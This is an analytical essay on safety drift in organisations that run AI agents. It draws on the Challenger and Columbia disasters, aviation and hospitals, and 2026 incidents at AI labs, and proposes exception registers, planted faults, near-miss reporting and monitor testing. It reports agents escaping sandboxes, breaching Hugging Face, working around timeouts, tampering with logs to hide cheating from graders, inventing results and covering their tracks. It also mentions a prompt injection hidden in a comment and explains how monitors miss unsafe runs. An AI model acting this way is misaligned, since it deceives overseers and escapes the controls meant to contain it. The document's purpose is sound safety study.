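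The objection is weaker against some parts of the OpenAI case. The rule that test agents should stay isolated existed before the incident, so investigators didn't invent the agents' deviation afterwards. The two employees also named a specific weakness in their emails before anyone knew what would happen. But a large company receives many warnings, and reporters look for the ones that came true. To know how much the emails should count, we would need the other warnings employees sent in the same months, including those about problems that never occurred.

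OpenAI probably holds records from before the breach that could separate drift from a failed response:

| Record | What drift would predict | What a failed response would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about agents outside their limits, month by month | Staff stop the run less and less often | No steady trend |
| Notes explaining the advice of 27 June | Staff call the behaviour normal, or mention earlier cases that ended well | Staff misread the alert, lacked authority or didn't know whom to tell |
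| Rules on when to stop a test | A clear rule that staff had ceased to apply | No rule, or an unclear one |
| History of monitoring on evaluations | Monitoring shrank, or a temporary gap became permanent | The same coverage throughout |

Each of these could count against the drift explanation, although according to the objection nothing can count against such explanations. The records would be more convincing if the people judging them didn't know the outcome. A company could mix the June alert with others from the same year, remove the dates, and ask experienced responders from elsewhere which tests they would have stopped. If most of them would have let the ExploitGym test continue, criticisms of the staff rely heavily on hindsight. If most would have stopped it, either OpenAI's standard was looser than its peers' or its staff didn't apply it.

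Researchers would also need the same records from companies that tested similar models without a breach. Failing that, they could choose several organisations that run agents, measure how often each one lets an exception stand, and see whether that predicts which ones later have incidents. California's lawsuit may make some of OpenAI's internal records public, but lawyers on each side will choose the ones that help their case.

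## Finding drift and correcting it

After an accident, ordinary untidiness looks like drift, so a team has to start measuring drift before one happens and keep measuring it. Six months of figures show which way practice is moving, which is hard to tell from a single month. The dental team already has most of the data it needs in its approval system, access settings and agent logs.

### What a team can measure before an accident

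Exceptions, and how long each has been open, are the easiest things to count. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found waivers on more than 3,000 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. An old waiver isn't necessarily unsafe, but NASA was relying on judgements made when the fleet was younger.

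The share of actions that reviewers approve is a weaker measure, since it can be high for both careful and careless reviewers. Recording how long each approval takes also helps. If a change takes two minutes to read and half of the approvals came within ten seconds, the reviewers can't have read those changes. But a long approval time proves little, since the reviewer may have opened the request and then done something else.

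To find out whether reviewers catch mistakes, the team can plant some. Suppose it adds 20 harmful changes a month to the review queue, disabled so they can't run. The design assumes reviewers catch nine in ten. If they catch 14 or fewer of the 20, the assumption is probably wrong, because reviewers that good would catch so few only about 1% of the time. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's paid testers would catch about three. The team would learn more about its approval step from one month of this than from five years without incidents, provided the planted changes resemble the agent's real mistakes and reviewers can't learn to spot them.

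The team can also use the logs to measure how often the agent departs from procedure, but the result depends on whether it divides by changes or by timeouts. In the earlier example, the agent made 300 changes a month, met 15 timeouts and worked around three. Suppose the team then repairs the tool so that it times out only three times a month, while the agent saves its workaround as a skill and uses it at every timeout. The agent still departs from procedure in 1% of changes, but its rate per timeout has risen from 20% to 100%. The team should compare the logs with both the original procedure and the current one, because a workaround that an amended rule allows no longer counts as a departure from the current procedure.

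Near misses also need to be compared with the number of unsafe actions attempted. The dental team's agent attempted ten unsafe actions each month, but the share blocked fell from 99% to zero as the team's checks disappeared. The falling count of blocked actions looked like improvement. To count the attempts, someone has to examine a sample of everything the agent did, including changes that caused no trouble.

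### A register of exceptions

The simplest tool for finding drift is a list. Had the dental team kept one, it would have looked like this by August:

| Opened | Exception | Why it seemed safe | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The agent may reuse a verification file up to 24 hours old if the tool times out | A person reads every change | No date |
| March | New fields and merges go through unread | The agent gets access for one change at a time | No date |
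| July | The agent has permanent access to the live database | A person reads every change | No date |

The third column is the most useful. The engineer who opened the access in July would have written there that a person reads every change, directly below a row showing that this had stopped being true in March. The February exception depended on the same check, so the team lead would have had a reason to reconsider that exception when she made her own change.

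In practice, neither of them would have opened the register, because neither thought of the change as an exception. The team therefore needs software that fills in the first two columns. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation*, a guide for its cloud customers, recommends recording an approved configuration and regularly comparing the live settings with it. Its examples of drift include a safety setting changed during an incident and an experimental override that nobody reverted. It also advises teams to review changes to an agent's instructions as strictly as code changes. Such a review would have caught the line telling the dental team's agent to use the latest file. AWS sells the tools it recommends, but the method works with any tool that can compare two files.

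Even a complete register would miss risk that rises only because the agent is doing more work, since nobody grants an exception for that. The team could add a row whenever the volume of work doubles or the model changes, and recheck whether each reason in the third column still holds.

### What agents' logs can show

Researchers had to follow nurses around hospital wards to learn how they worked around the bar-code scanners, whereas an agent's program can record every command, every refusal and the text the model wrote while deciding what to do. After the July incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that its agents' probing had increased during training.

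OpenAI had this evidence before the incident but didn't know what to look for, and it says hindsight improved its searches. A full log therefore gives an organisation a chance to detect drift early, provided it doesn't wait for an accident to read the log. Reading everything is impossible at this scale, so it has to rely on samples and automated monitors.

Agents can also try to alter the record. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it saw affected the logs that graders and monitors use, and the models described the deception openly in their reasoning. This is reassuring about those models, but the attempts show why an organisation should store logs where the agent can't write to them.

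An agent's own summary is weaker evidence than the log. The dental team's agent may report "backup verified" when it has checked only the previous day's file. A program that compares the file's date with the date of the change would expose the shortcut without anyone having to judge what the agent intended.

### Thresholds and monitors that drift

A team that watches these figures still has to set the limit at which a figure becomes a concern, and that limit can move too. The Rogers Commission found that NASA's system for tracking problems kept only those "outside the data base" of previous flights. Every flight with a damaged seal extended the data base, so damage on the next flight had to be worse to count as a problem.

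The dental team could do the same with arithmetic. Suppose it accepts verification files up to 24 hours old, and an alert warns it if the limit rises by more than 30% in a month. If the team raises the limit by 25% a month for five months, the alert never goes off, but the limit reaches 73 hours, three times the original. Comparing each month's limit with the original as well as with the previous month's would reveal the drift early.

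Monitors drift when people adjust them to reduce false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 runs a month, ten of them unsafe, and a monitor flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless runs. The team gets about 109 alerts, 8% of them real, and spends about 55 hours reviewing them at half an hour each. Someone then adjusts the monitor so that it flags only 0.2% of harmless runs but catches six of the ten unsafe ones. Now 23% of the alerts are real and reviewing them takes 13 hours. The figures the team sees every day have improved, but the monitor misses four unsafe runs a month instead of one.

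The only way to see the loss is to test the monitor on known unsafe runs, as with the planted changes. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary of US government guidance published in October 2026, lists attacking one's own monitors as a recommended practice. Another is to place "canaries", harmless decoys that no agent should touch, outside the agents' permitted area. A canary needs little adjustment because any contact with it is a warning, but it detects only agents that come across it.

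### Reporting near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

Two years later, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, and an increase may just mean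 that people trust the system more.

Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system for AI based on this model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also points to aviation, healthcare and industry, where records of accidents and near misses are used to review single cases and to analyse many together.

Protection from blame would also matter to the people who supervise agents, since an engineer who approved a bad command has the same reasons to keep quiet as a pilot. An agent has no licence to lose, but a developer that uses agents' admissions to find and penalise bad behaviour in training may reward the agents that don't admit to it. For this reason, the October guidance recommends "training-safe recovery", in which a developer responding to an incident in training avoids both reinforcing the behaviour and making it harder to detect next time.

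METR proposed a more intensive scheme shortly after OpenAI disclosed its July incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a sandbox, inventing results or covering their tracks.

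An investigation of this kind would cover which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. They might also retrain a model without some of that data, which could show how much of the probing at OpenAI came from rewarding it. METR admits a full investigation could take weeks or months. That's too slow for every blocked command, so companies would still need something like the aviation system for the many minor cases.

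### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The document calls these systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines a control incident as an event involving "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator put in place. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

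A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone, so the ten runs in which agents overstepped during the UK institute's tests would count if the agencies judged the actions significant. It also matters that the definition includes implicit policies, because the testers had never told the agents to leave real people alone.

The word "uninstructed" excludes anything that the operator or an attacker directed the agent to do. Applied to the dental team, the definition gives these results:

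| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| The agent reuses an old verification file of its own accord | Yes, if the team considers it significant |
| The agent does the same after someone adds the shortcut to its instructions | No, because the operator instructed it |
| A hidden message in a clinic's comment makes the agent delete appointments | No, because an attacker instructed it |
| The team lead stops reading routine changes | No, because the agent did nothing |

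The first two rows describe the same action with the same risk. When a team accepts a workaround and writes it into the agent's instructions, the number of control incidents falls. A company that reported only these incidents could therefore show a steadily improving record while its practice drifted. Separating what an agent does on its own from what people tell it to do makes sense for the agencies' purpose, which wasn't to measure drift. But anyone who uses the count to judge an organisation's safety should also look at its register of exceptions.

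Reporting is also incomplete. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to set severity scores for incidents but list scoring as an area for future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists information sharing as unfinished work. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, suggests that a shared record include the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, how people detected the breach and the conditions under which work resumed. It also recommends separating observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent.

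Companies have less reason to file such reports than pilots do. National Law Review expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and advises companies to consider having lawyers direct investigations so that the findings can stay confidential. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes near misses harder to share. The American aviation system offers protection in exchange for a report, but the voluntary practices offer nothing comparable.

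TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, objects that the guidance is written for the companies running the agents and overlooks the outsiders they harm. It also argues that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The dental team's permanent access is an example of this gap.

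### Enforce the rule, rewrite it or remove the obstacle

Once a team has found a gap between rule and practice, it has to decide which of the two should change. *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations that Fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, and safety comes from following it, so an organisation that finds a gap should train its staff and enforce the rule. In the second, a procedure is one resource among several, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. Under this model, the organisation should try to understand why the gap exists.

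Dekker describes two ways to go wrong with a rule. People may adapt it without knowing what it protects, or follow it when the situation demands something else. He illustrates the second with Swissair Flight 111, whose crew smelled smoke in 1998 and worked through their checklists while a fire spread. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people aboard. Canadian investigators concluded that the fire had left too little time for a safe landing whatever the crew did. The case shows how hard the choice was, but it is poor evidence that following the checklist caused the deaths.

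Erik Hollnagel, who led the work on EUROCONTROL's white paper, goes further in the direction of Dekker's second model. He calls the traditional approach Safety-I, which studies failures so that as few things as possible go wrong. Safety-II studies ordinary work, including the adjustments that make it succeed, so that as many things as possible go right.

This is useful advice for the dental team, which has looked only at the three timeouts a month that its agent works around. If a second attempt worked in eight of the other 12, and the agent stopped and asked a person in the remaining four, the team would learn that trying again usually works and that the agent sometimes needs someone to ask. But Safety-II gives poor guidance if "going right" only means that the clinics got their change, because they also got it in the three workarounds. The team has to count a change as a success only if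 the checks worked too.

The second model is also riskier with agents than with experienced staff. In Li and colleagues' workplace tests, agents often committed violations that they later judged unethical. An agent can reasonably choose how to write a database change, but the evidence so far doesn't support letting it decide whether the backup needs checking.

For each gap between a rule and current practice, the team can ask what the rule protects and whether the practice still protects it. The team's three exceptions then need different treatment.

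- **Old verification files.** The rule asks for a verified backup before every change, which takes most of an hour and is hopeless at 10,000 changes a month. A spare machine could instead verify one backup after another, about 720 a month, so that the newest verified copy is never more than about two hours old. The database tool would check the copy itself and refuse to run if it was older. This removes the obstacle and rewrites the rule, but the clinics can still recover almost everything.
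- **Unread changes.** New fields rarely destroy anything, whereas a wrong merge can mix two patients' records. The team could rewrite the rule so that people read every merge and only a sample of the new fields.
- **Permanent access.** Approval depends on the access limit, so the team should enforce the original rule. It first has to repair the system that kept failing at night, or someone will open the access again.

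Koppel and colleagues advised hospitals to make following the policy easier than departing from it, and that advice applies to all three. Rewriting a rule is the most tempting choice for a busy team because it immediately makes the written rule match practice. Officially approved rule changes also lengthened the maintenance intervals that contributed to the Flight 261 crash.

### Rules written after an accident

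After the mixed-up patient records, the dental company would probably tighten everything, as most organisations do. Suppose it requires two people to read every change. At two minutes a reading, checking 10,000 changes a month would take about 667 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. If the company provides only the hours of one full-time employee, each reading gets 29 seconds, and each reader knows that somebody else is checking too.

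In Snook's model, staff drop the parts of a rule that don't fit ordinary days. A rule written after an accident starts out fitting ordinary work less well than the old one did, so staff have more reason to drop parts of it. Tightening the rules can therefore start the next drift. Barkett and colleagues also argue that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, because organisations normalise risk while following their rules.

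A company may still need to change its rules after an accident. Amazon closed a gap after its December outage by requiring peer review for access to live systems. Whether that fix lasts depends partly on how long reviewers spend on each request a year later. A limit enforced by software, such as the database tool's refusal to run without a recent backup, creates less pressure to work around it than one that takes up people's time. But if it often blocks legitimate work, agents and staff will look for a way around it.

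### Expiry dates, evidence and the power to stop

An exception with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. If the team lead's March exception had lasted 30 days at a time, someone would have had to renew it in April, May and June, and people would have remembered it when the engineer opened the access in July.

Renewing an exception can itself become routine. In 1985, after severe seal damage on one flight, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further shuttle launches, which a manager had to waive each time. The Rogers Commission found that he waived it for six flights in a row. Challenger then flew with no record of a waiver, or even of a constraint. Each waiver expired after one flight, as intended, but the manager who waived the constraint had also imposed it, and he needed no new evidence to waive it again. An access permission has the advantage that a computer can end it. The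 team can also require someone else to approve renewals and limit how many times an exception can be renewed.

At NASA, people who urged caution had to prove that a flight was unsafe. Requiring evidence from whoever wants to loosen a check would reverse that burden. Barkett and colleagues suggest treating earlier successful releases as precedent rather than proof, and requiring fresh evidence of safety for each more capable AI system. They also want companies to record safety objections formally and answer them in writing. The written reasons could then be used in their test of whether a company was learning or normalising risk.

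The standard of evidence for dropping a check has to be one a team can meet. If the team lead had to show from clean runs alone that dropping approval was safe, she might need millions of them, and the team would keep every check forever, useful or not. That would encourage the quiet workarounds the standard was supposed to prevent. A month-long test with planted faulty changes would be a fairer requirement. It could show that reviewers were catching almost nothing, in which case dropping the step would lose little protection.

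Someone outside the team that has to deliver the work should also have the power to stop it. Barkett and colleagues recommend safety staff who can delay or halt a release and can't be overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Formal independence may not be enough. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission called for a safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA, and NASA created one. But the Columbia board found in 2003 that safety staff across the agency still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. In the 737 MAX case, the aviation regulator was a separate organisation, but its managers overruled their own engineers.

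The Columbia board recommended an independent authority that would own the technical requirements and every waiver to them, combining the power to stop work with control of exceptions. This evidence comes from accident investigations, which show more clearly how such arrangements fail than how often they succeed. No trial compares organisations that have them with similar ones that don't. A team can at least test its own arrangement by staging an unsafe run and timing how long someone takes to stop it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such drills.

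### What the laboratories changed in 2026

The reforms OpenAI described in August address several of the failures that preceded its July incident. Under the new arrangement, automated monitors read models' reasoning during training and evaluation as well as in internal coding work, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

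The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the agents' activity was real but let the test continue, and the rule would have required them to pause it. But the rule gives people a reason to decide quickly that an alert is false, especially when a pause would delay a large training run. OpenAI could detect this by tracking the share of alerts that staff dismiss and how long they take to dismiss them. If dismissals become faster and more common while the alerts stay the same, practice has started to drift from the rule.

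Other parts were unfinished in August. OpenAI was still developing severity-based triggers that will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as unauthorised coordination between separate runs. It also planned to specify who can pause work and who can approve a restart, and to build software that ends an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Pausing the environments acts closer to the source of drift, since models can learn workarounds from faulty training tasks, but a pause alone does not fix those tasks. To judge whether this one helped, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic changed in the environments and how often models worked around their limits before and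 after.

There is little independent evidence yet that any of these reforms work. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the company developed that monitoring after studying the breach, so it should detect that breach. METR couldn't check the claim because its investigation, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, excluded OpenAI's planned remedies. The October guidance recommends replaying an incident to confirm that stronger controls would have caught it. This is worth doing, but it is a weak test. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July would probably have stopped a replay of the June attack, but agents found a new route within two days.

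Outsiders can track how long it takes to discover an incident. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm one from May. The delays in the Anthropic and Google cases began before the August reforms, so they don't show that the reforms failed. Shorter delays in 2027 would be better evidence that the reforms worked, especially if outside testers had planted some of the violations and knew when each one occurred.
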